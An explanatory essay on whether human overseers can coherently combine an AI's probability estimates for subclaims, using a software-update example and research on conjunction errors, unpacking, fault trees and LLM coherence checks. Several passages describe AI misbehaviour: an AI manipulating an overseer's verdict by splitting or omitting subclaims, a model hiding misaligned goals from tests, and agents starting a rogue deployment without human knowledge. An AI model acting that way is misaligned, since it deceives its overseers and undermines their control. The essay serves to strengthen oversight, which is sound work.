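# Can human overseers coherently combine probability estimates supplied by AI systems?

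## What it means to combine probabilities coherently

In human oversight of AI, a person called the *overseer* accepts, rejects or grades what an AI system produces. The system may give the overseer a conclusion supported by several smaller claims, or *subclaims*, each with a probability. The *decomposition* is the division of the conclusion into subclaims, together with the rule that links them back to it. Before reaching a verdict, the overseer has to combine the probabilities into one. Probability theory sets rules for doing so, and a set of probabilities that obeys them is *coherent*. Few experiments have tested whether people can do this whole task when the numbers come from an AI system. Most of the evidence comes from jurors, physicians and laboratory participants doing similar tasks.

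Suppose an AI system has written an update to a company's payment software and argues that the update is safe to deploy. It offers four subclaims:

- the new code does what its specification requires (90%);
- the update is compatible with the other programs that depend on it (80%);
- it opens no new security hole (85%);
- engineers can reverse it within minutes if something breaks (90%).

The update is safe if and only if all four hold. The overseer will approve it only if the probability that it is safe is above 75%. Each of the four probabilities is above 75%, but the simplest calculation, multiplying them together, gives a 55% probability that the update is safe.

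An overseer may need three operations here, and they use different arithmetic:

- *Combining* takes probabilities for different subclaims and yields one for the conclusion: 90%, 80%, 85% and 90% become 55%.
- *Pooling* merges several sources' probabilities for the same claim: three AI systems put compatibility at 70%, 80% and 90%, and the overseer needs a single figure.
- *Bayesian updating* revises a probability in the light of new evidence: the overseer tries the update on a test server, sees an error, and has to decide how far below 80% compatibility should now fall.

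Confusing the operations can reverse the decision. Averaging is a reasonable first way to pool three opinions about compatibility, but averaging the probabilities of the four subclaims gives 86%, which leads to approval. People who judge such arguments unaided often give estimates closer to the mean than to the product.

### The rules

A claim that two or more things are all true is a *conjunction*. For two subclaims A and B,

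P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. With four subclaims the chain simply continues, each link conditional on the ones before it:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C).

If the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others, the overseer can multiply their unconditional probabilities: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.55.

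The independence assumption is probably false for this software, because code that meets its specification is more likely to be compatible with the code around it. Suppose that compatibility rises to 88% given correct code, security to 92% given both, and reversibility to 95% given all three. The product is then 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95, or 69%, which is closer to the threshold but still too low for approval.

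Even an overseer who knows nothing about how the subclaims depend on each other can confine the answer to a range. A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part, so the ceiling is 80%. The floor is 100% minus the sum of the probabilities that each subclaim is false (10%, 20%, 15% and 10%), or 45%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use both this floor and the product to assess safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Their derivation mistakenly treats the floor as exact when the subclaims are independent. The product is the right figure in that case, and the floor is exact only when no two subclaims can be false together.

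A probability above 75% for the software update can therefore be coherent, but only if the overseer believes that the four subclaims are almost always true or false together. The AI's four numbers don't support that belief.

For new evidence the rule is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the error on the test server would appear with 10% of compatible updates and 60% of incompatible ones, the ratio is one sixth. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them from 4 to two thirds, which is a probability of 40%. Replacing 80% with 40% in the simple product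 lowers the probability of the whole conclusion from 55% to 28%, provided the error is evidence only about compatibility.

Pooling has no single rule of this kind. The right formula depends on how much information the sources share.

### Coherent, calibrated and accurate

Coherence depends on how probabilities relate to one another. An overseer who puts compatibility at 80% and the safety of the whole update at 86% is incoherent however the update turns out, because it cannot be safe without being compatible. The traditional way to show this is with a bet. Suppose the overseer pays 86 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the update is safe, and sells for 80 cents a ticket worth a dollar if it is compatible. The overseer is down six cents and can never recover them, because whenever the first ticket pays a dollar, the overseer owes a dollar on the second. A set of bets that guarantees a loss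 is called a *Dutch book*.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Suppose the AI assigns 99% to each of the four subclaims, treats them as independent, and reports 96% for the conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, but if half of the updates given such a figure cause an outage, the overseer cannot use it to predict what will happen. These probabilities lack *calibration*, which is the agreement of stated probabilities with frequencies. Among claims given 70%, for example, about 70% should turn out true.

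An AI can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an overseer tell safe updates from unsafe ones. If 70% of all updates are safe, for example, it can report 70% for every update. Calibrated estimates for individual subclaims also don't guarantee a calibrated estimate that all of them hold. If two subclaims each hold in 90% of cases, both hold in anywhere from 80% of cases, if they never fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

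Accuracy is closeness to what actually happened, and the usual measure of it is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a claim that is either true or false, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the software update fails, an overseer who had said 55% scores 0.30 and one who had said 96% scores 0.92. If it works, they score 0.20 and 0.002. Because an overconfident overseer can score better on a single outcome, comparisons need many cases. Over many cases, stating the right probability gives the best average score. For updates that are safe 55% of the time, an answer of 55% averages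 0.248, while an answer of 86%, the mean of the subclaims' probabilities, averages 0.344.

### Where overseers meet the task

Developers train AI models partly on the judgements of human raters, who grade or compare a model's answers. Training pushes the model towards the answers raters prefer, so a rater who is too impressed by long chains of individually plausible steps will reward the model for producing them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a research workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that this feedback is distorted by biases known from decades of research on judgement, and that this research has rarely been applied to open-ended evaluation of language. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it.

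A second setting is *debate*, an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker model judges the arguments. The judge has to settle several contested points and then weigh them together. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people one AI-written debate each and found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

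Safety assessments pose the same problem on a larger scale, although their claims usually come from a company's staff and their readers are executives, regulators or outside evaluators. Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks: the claim that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. The fragment rests on seven probabilities, three for subclaims and four for the premises that justify each inference. With illustrative figures that included 60%, 90% and 80% for the subclaims, the product came to about 20% and the floor to zero. To reach 95% for the fragment, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues think is extremely difficult to achieve. The software update has only four subclaims and a lower bar, but each subclaim would still need about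 93%.

In practice, assessors often express probabilities in words. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, assesses the developer Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. The reviewers marked themselves "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. They also found significant issues in the analysis of three of the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. They still agreed with the overall conclusion, and in effect described a Bayesian update in words when they added that they would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

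That verdict may well be coherent. The four general claims overlap as lines of defence, so the conclusion can still hold if one is weak, unlike in the software update case, where one failed subclaim defeats the conclusion. But the risks from the eight pathways add up, and a reader who is told that each contributes "little" risk cannot work out the total.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to the software example. METR sorted six key facts under means, motive and opportunity, and asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, though not the means to make one highly robust. The strength of that conclusion depends on what probability "plausibly" stands for. A reader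 could fairly call each of three conditions plausible at 70%, but if they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 34%.

An overseer also has to specify which conclusion each probability is about. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An overseer needs a separate probability for each of those claims.

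### The appeal to social science

AI safety researchers have asked whether people can do this work since at least 2019, when Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, put the question to psychologists, economists and other social scientists in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and check its facts may reach answers they could not have found alone, but debaters may exploit a judge's strong biases. Irving and Askell suspected that debate fails when judges are below some threshold of ability, and did not know whether people are above it. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the debaters. Language models can now fill that role, and wrote the debates that Liu and colleagues used.

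Irving and Askell asked seven things:

1. How well do people judge without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Which restrictions on debaters make judging easier?
7. How can people judge better together?

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" by following the model of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. They suggested that wording questions in terms of frequencies might reduce known biases. They also pointed out that majority voting in a group strengthens weakly good judgement and worsens weakly bad judgement, and that merging probabilities may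 be more complicated than counting votes. They doubted that simple gambles make good material for a debate, because a short calculation can settle the answer. Multiplying four numbers is also a short calculation, but people can still argue about whether the numbers and the assumption of independence are right.

Their own trials were informal. In one debate, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson who sat in believed the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

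The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up their questions through the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began in 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports a first round of over £27 million for more than 60 projects, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists cognitive science among their fields.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page on human supervision in the fund's research agenda, opens with the problem of "systematic human error". Raters have idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots, all of which affect the judgements used in training. AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters, that any AI systems that assist the raters are also less expert than the model, and that each output has a true quality which someone could in principle find out.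 The aim is to design a procedure that steers the model towards good outputs despite the raters' flaws. AISI treats this as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that works out rules under which imperfect participants produce a good collective result.

AISI derives eight subproblems from Irving and Askell, but none of them covers how one person should combine probabilities for different subclaims. The two closest to the overseer's task are about pooling: whether to weight ratings by the raters' confidence, and whether to merge the ratings of several people. The other six are about discussion among raters, time for reflection, surface signs of trustworthiness, questions put to the model, help from weaker AI systems, and a second copy of the model that criticises the first.

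AISI comes closer elsewhere on the page, where it calls for experiments with people on *stability*, meaning that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the result. It says it knows of no earlier work on the question. In the software update example, raising the probability of each of the four subclaims by three percentage points, a difference that few overseers could defend or dispute, raises their product from 55% to 63%.

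## Checking the AI's breakdown and its numbers

The 55% for the software update depends on the AI's four subclaims, its rule that the update is safe if and only if all four hold, and its four probabilities. An error in any of these carries through the multiplication to the conclusion. An overseer should check the breakdown before the numbers, since an accurate probability for the wrong subclaim is of little use.

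### How dividing a claim changes its judged probability

People often give the same event different probabilities when its description changes. Two psychologists, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, built a theory around this in *Support Theory* (1994). Each description has a *support* value s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

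P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also assumes that a general description gets no more support than a list of the cases it covers, and that the list gets no more than its cases would get separately. For a description H that covers two cases, H₁ and H₂,

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

People tend to judge "homicide" less probable than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two are the same event. Listing the cases, which psychologists call *unpacking*, can draw people's attention to possibilities they had overlooked or neglected.

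Suppose an overseer sees three times as much support for "the update is safe" as for "the update is unsafe". The judged probability that it is safe is 75%, exactly at the threshold for approval. The AI can change this probability without giving the overseer any new information about the software. If it lists the ways the update could fail, and the list raises the support for "unsafe" by half, the probability drops to 3/4.5, or 67%. If it instead lists the ways the update could succeed, and the support for "safe" rises by half, the probability rises to 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

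Experts show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses listed separately. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

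The doctors in that survey knew their numbers had to add up to 100%. When each person judges only one possibility, the total has no such constraint. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and gave each physician one of four outcomes to judge. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, yet the averages added up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and of dying during it at 21%.

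Individuals contradict themselves in the same way. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 Stanford students and staff how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four subjects, given one course the student had taken. Only seven participants gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less. The totals were larger for a course that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics, than for one that fitted none of them, such as modern physics. An overseer may make the same mistake with an error log that fits all four suspected bugs, judging each bug more probable even though the log is no evidence for one over another.

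One explanation is that people judge a probability from a small number of remembered or imagined cases and then pull the result towards 50%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) uses a formula of this kind. A person who considers N cases, with a pull of strength α, gives an event of probability P the estimate (N × P + α) / (N + 2α). If M outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, the estimates exceed 100% by

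(M − 2) × α / (N + 2α).

With eight cases and a pull of 1, the excess is zero for two outcomes, 20 percentage points for four and 40 for six. The formula fits the medical students' near-perfect 99%, and means that a finer division produces a larger error. Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the problem. In *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007), totals exceeded 100% for all three medical cases, whether people answered in words, in numbers or on a scale with both.

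Unpacking also changes decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache, with a sentence noting that many diagnoses were possible. When the sentence named only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions.

### Missing and split branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and the mechanics divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing. They should have moved every breakdown from those branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only half the correct amount.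 For example, if the missing branches accounted for 40 breakdowns, about 20 would be spread over the other named branches instead. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

A branch also seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting its branches made little difference.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. People may fail to think of the absent causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to be complete. The third explanation is a particular worry with AI systems because their lists tend to look thorough.

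Whoever divides a claim can therefore influence the verdict without stating anything false. Suppose the software update also rewrites customer records, with an 85% chance of damaging none of them. Adding "it damages no customer records" as a fifth subclaim would lower the product from 55% to 47%. If the AI leaves this subclaim out, the fault-tree results suggest that most overseers won't notice. An AI arguing against the update could divide "it opens a new security hole" into six kinds of hole to make that one risk look like most of the danger.

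None of these doctors, students and mechanics was overseeing an AI system, but their errors suggest some precautions. An overseer can write a short list of possible failures before reading the AI's list, and then compare the two. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, and unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence. The overseer can also add a subclaim for whatever is missing, such as "nothing outside this list makes the update unsafe". Giving that subclaim a probability of 95% would lower the product from 55% to 52%.

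No standard correction will work, because unpacking an event sometimes lowers its judged probability instead of raising it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples of a category left its judged probability unchanged, while listing unusual ones lowered it. Redden and Frederick ran six studies for *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) and found that detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They concluded that people took the effort of processing a complicated description as a sign that the event was improbable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described conditions in which the probabilities of the parts add up to less than 100% in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*.

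Putting numbers on the parts can also lower the judged total. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), participants who saw an outcome's probability split into several components judged the outcome 0.70 standard deviations less likely than participants who saw only the total. The gap disappeared when the researchers presented the task as a maths problem, so many participants could evidently add the numbers but hadn't realised they should.

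### When a long product is too low

An overseer who multiplies correctly can also go wrong by setting the probability of each step too low. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each has a 99% chance of being right given the ones before it. The conclusion then has an 82% chance of being right, but an overseer who is reluctant to go above 95% for anything will calculate 36%. Each understatement is small, but they compound, so a critic can make almost any conclusion look improbable by asking for more and more detail.

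Ignoring the links between steps lowers the result further. In the software example, it gave 55% instead of 69%. If the AI doesn't say whether each probability is conditional on the earlier subclaims, the overseer has to ask.

A product also leaves out any route to the conclusion that doesn't pass through every subclaim. The full calculation is

P(safe) = P(all hold) × P(safe | all hold) + P(not all hold) × P(safe | not all hold).

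The original rule sets the last of these probabilities to zero. Suppose instead that the company will first release the update to a few customers and can catch some problems there, so that 40% of updates that fail a subclaim still do no harm. The 55% then becomes 73%, and the 69% becomes 82%. With both corrections, the update passes the 75% threshold that it failed in the simple calculation.

For each subclaim, the overseer should ask whether the conclusion could still be true if the subclaim were false. If so, the AI has to estimate how likely the conclusion would be in that case.

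### Does dividing a question make the answer more accurate?

Evidence from AI forecasters mildly favours breaking questions into subquestions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions about future events and later determines the answers. On one set of these questions, an AI forecaster had a Brier score of 0.132 when it broke each question into subquestions and 0.141 when it did not (lower is better). Bosse and colleagues treat the subquestions as a form of extra research, so the improvement may not come entirely from the division itself.

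*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using seven recent models. In one type of problem, a model was given reports from several sources, each with a track record, and had to judge how likely a claim was to be true. In one query it estimated the claim's probability directly. In separate queries it estimated the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful and if it was careless. Potash combined these separate estimates with the formula for total probability, as in the software example above, then compared this result and the direct estimate with the true probability, which the design of the problem determined exactly.

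Neither method was better overall. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers differed by more than 0.5 on a log-odds scale (about 12 percentage points for probabilities near 50%), the assembled answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. DeepSeek's mistakes were mostly in its estimates of the hidden fact each problem depended on, such as whether the source was careful. An overseer can't assume that a conclusion assembled from subclaims is better than the AI's direct estimate, but asking for both takes little effort, and a wide gap between them is a reason to check more carefully.

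### Testing an AI's numbers against the rules of probability

Coherence tests need no knowledge of the right answer, which makes them useful to an overseer who can't check the facts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used sums that must come to zero for anyone who obeys the rules of probability. One such sum is

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0.

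A model that answers 50% to every question gets 0.5 instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths found that language models deviated from zero in much the same ways as people.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind for forecasts of real events. They treated a model's probabilities as prices and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, a version of the Dutch book. A model failed a check if its error was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows results for six of the checks. The failures are from o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A high correlation means that forecasters who broke the rule more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores. In each cell, the first figure is for questions from forecasting websites and the second is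 for questions based on news articles.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies between its floor and its ceiling | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
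| Chain of three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

The model's estimates broke the conjunction rule least often, but that rule is also easy to satisfy. If A is 60% likely and B is 70% likely, any estimate from 30% to 60% for both together passes. The conditional check allows only one answer and is much closer to what an overseer needs, because it tests the multiplication used to combine the steps of an argument.

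Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concludes that most language models already handle nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. Other results vary with the rule being tested. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its conjunction-rule violations by 75% but increased its negation errors by 46%. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts across 50 English test items, and the worst did so 10% of the time. The same five models each failed between 28% and 33% of a second set of items, which tested whether probabilities moved in the right direction as a "dose" increased.

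The way a user extracts a number also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3.8-27B had an average negation error of 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from how likely the model was to start its answer with each possible word. Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly, had an error of 0.064, though its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options added up to 114%.

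By October 2026 the best models were nearly coherent on Potash's problems. Direct and assembled answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Every model did well on simple calculations with all the numbers stated, but DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave contradictory answers when the claim was a conjunction of linked subclaims, even with every number supplied. The gaps were widest when the claim was such a conjunction and the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful"). There the average gap was 0.64 in log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or 15 to 19 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Many real arguments are more like these problems than like calculations with every number stated. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

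Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, which separates unstable answers from contradictory ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's contradictions persisted in every wording. An overseer could therefore shrink GLM's gaps by asking several times and averaging the answers.

### Repairing an incoherent set

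Suppose an AI gives claim A 60%, claim B 70% and "A and B" 65%. These estimates are incoherent because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. One repair is to choose the coherent estimates that minimize the sum of the squared changes. This moves both A and "A and B" to their midpoint, 62.5%, and leaves B at 70%.

The new numbers have a better total Brier score in every possible outcome. The table shows the total for each outcome, which is the sum of the squared errors for all three claims.

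| What happens | Original total | Repaired total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.3725 | 0.37125 |
| Only A true | 1.0725 | 1.02125 |
| Only B true | 0.8725 | 0.87125 |
| Neither true | 1.2725 | 1.27125 |

The result behind this goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, and Joel Predd and colleagues later extended it from squared error to other scoring rules. In its geometric proof, each set of three probabilities is a point in space, and so is each of the four possible outcomes. The coherent sets are exactly the mixtures of the four outcome points, and together they fill a solid shape without dents. If a point lies outside this shape, moving it to the nearest point in the shape brings it closer to every point in the shape, including the four outcomes. Each squared distance falls by at least the squared length of the move. The move here was 0.025 on each of two claims,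 which gives a minimum of 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125, the smallest improvement in the table.

The improvement is small and applies only to the total. If A turns out false, the repair has made the estimate for A worse by raising it from 60% to 62.5%. The overseer also can't tell from the repair which of the original numbers was the bad one. If an AI puts compatibility at 80% and the safety of the whole update at 86%, the nearest coherent set puts both at 83% and leaves the other three subclaims unchanged. This removes the contradiction, but 83% is still far above the 55% and 69% from the earlier calculations, and the overseer would still approve the update.

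Tests with AI forecasters have had similarly modest results. Paleka and colleagues repaired a model's forecasts by generating related questions and adjusting the answers to agree. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule that the repair targeted, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 forecast real events using news searches, along with related questions such as the opposite of each event. Adjusting the forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. That score covered only the original questions, and de Finetti's result does not guarantee an improvement on those questions alone.

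Yuan and colleagues got much better results with a different repair. They trained a second model to read all the related forecasts together with the reasoning behind each, and to revise them jointly. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, although small contradictions remained. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. An untrained model that reconciled the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. For an overseer, a contradiction is therefore a reason to re-examine the reasoning. If 86% and 80% can't both be right, the AI should explain each number before anyone averages them.

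### From coherence to accuracy

Incoherent forecasters tend to be less accurate, but part of the reason is that more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues combined all ten checks and found correlations with the Brier score of 0.62 and 0.49 on their two sets of questions. Errors on a general knowledge test correlated with it almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check had much stronger correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71.

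Potash's results are more useful to someone using a single AI, because they compare different answers from the same model. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps between direct and assembled answers correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was wide, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was narrow. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth.

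These correlations support *coherence weighting*, which gives more weight to sources that break fewer rules. It works only if the rules are hard to satisfy by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. It fails the conditional check because, if A has a 50% probability and B has a 50% probability given A, the probability of both should be 25%.

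An AI whose estimates are coherent still needs a record of accuracy. AI forecasters now have a strong record on questions about world events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, had a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. About 29% of those events happened, so always answering 29% would have scored about 0.21.

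An AI with a good record on elections and interest rates may not be calibrated about software, so an overseer needs its record on the same kind of claim. *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such a record, though it studied people rather than AIs. Its 376 participants judged 1,200 general knowledge claims and were overconfident on average. Stinson and colleagues used half the claims to measure each person's bias and overconfidence, corrected that person's answers on the other half, and then pooled the corrected answers. The pooled verdicts were right about 82% of the time, compared with 77% without the correction. Applying the same average correction to everyone gave no benefit.

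To correct for overconfidence, the overseer divides a source's log-odds by the factor by which the source overstates its evidence. If past updates show that the AI overstates its evidence by a factor of two, the overseer halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, which is 75%. The four subclaims fall from 90%, 80%, 85% and 90% to 75%, 67%, 70% and 75%, and their simple product falls from 55% to 26%.

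## Combining the steps of one argument

An overseer who accepts the AI's four numbers for the software update still has to combine them. Multiplying them gives 55%, which is below the 75% threshold, so the overseer would reject the update. Averaging them gives 86%, so the overseer would approve it. Averaging is wrong however the subclaims are related, and multiplying is also wrong if they are linked.

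### The limits on a conjunction

We can derive the floor of 45% and the ceiling of 80% by counting. Among 100 hypothetical updates like this one, 10 don't meet their specification, 20 are incompatible with other programs, 15 open a security hole, and 10 are hard to reverse.

If the faults pile up in the same updates, only the 20 incompatible ones are unsafe, which leaves 80. If no update has two faults, 55 are unsafe, which leaves 45. For any number of steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

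max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The probability that every step of an argument holds cannot be higher than the probability of its least likely step. If the steps have different probabilities, their mean is always above this limit, so averaging gives an incoherent answer. If the probabilities are all equal, the mean equals the limit, and is right only if the steps always hold or fail together.

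The overseer would approve the update only if the subclaims were linked closely enough that at least 75 of the 80 compatible updates, or 94%, were free of the other three faults. If the subclaims are independent, 69% of compatible updates are free of those faults (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90). The linked probabilities that gave 69% for the whole update raise this share to 87%, which is still too low.

The limits are less useful for long arguments. Ten steps at 90% each could give a conclusion with any probability from 0% to 90%. The product of the ten probabilities is 35%, and their mean is still 90%.

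### Rating the whole above a part

Experiments with gambles and character sketches resemble oversight the least, but they show the basic error. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event, such as drawing one marble from an urn, and a gamble on a series of draws. Their choices suggested that they judged the series by the probability of a single draw. They overestimated the chance that every draw would succeed and underestimated the chance that at least one would. If each of seven draws has a 90% chance of success, all seven succeed only 48% of the time.

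Both mistakes would make the software update look safer than it is. The chance of at least one fault is 45% if the faults are independent, but no single fault is more than 20% likely. An overseer who judges the overall chance by the chances of the individual faults will underestimate it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for a more blatant error, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. No belief about how the parts depend on each other can justify such an answer, because a conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be "a bank teller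 and active in the feminist movement" than to be a bank teller.

Training helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, ranked the two statements in a list of eight, and 85% committed the fallacy. In a simpler version with rating scales, 36% of graduate students who had taken statistics courses committed it, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

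Critics replied that participants may have taken "Linda is a bank teller", when it appeared next to the longer statement, to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, or may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out both readings. When the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated the longer statement higher. When students chose which statement to bet on, with no mention of probability, 56% chose the longer one.

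Later replications also found lower rates of the fallacy. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that used bets, or that added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, and puts their rates between 10% and 50%. In experiments that asked how many women like Linda fit each description, the rates were usually 20% to 40%. The original wording therefore seems to explain a large part of the 85%, but some people still commit the fallacy when the wording is changed.

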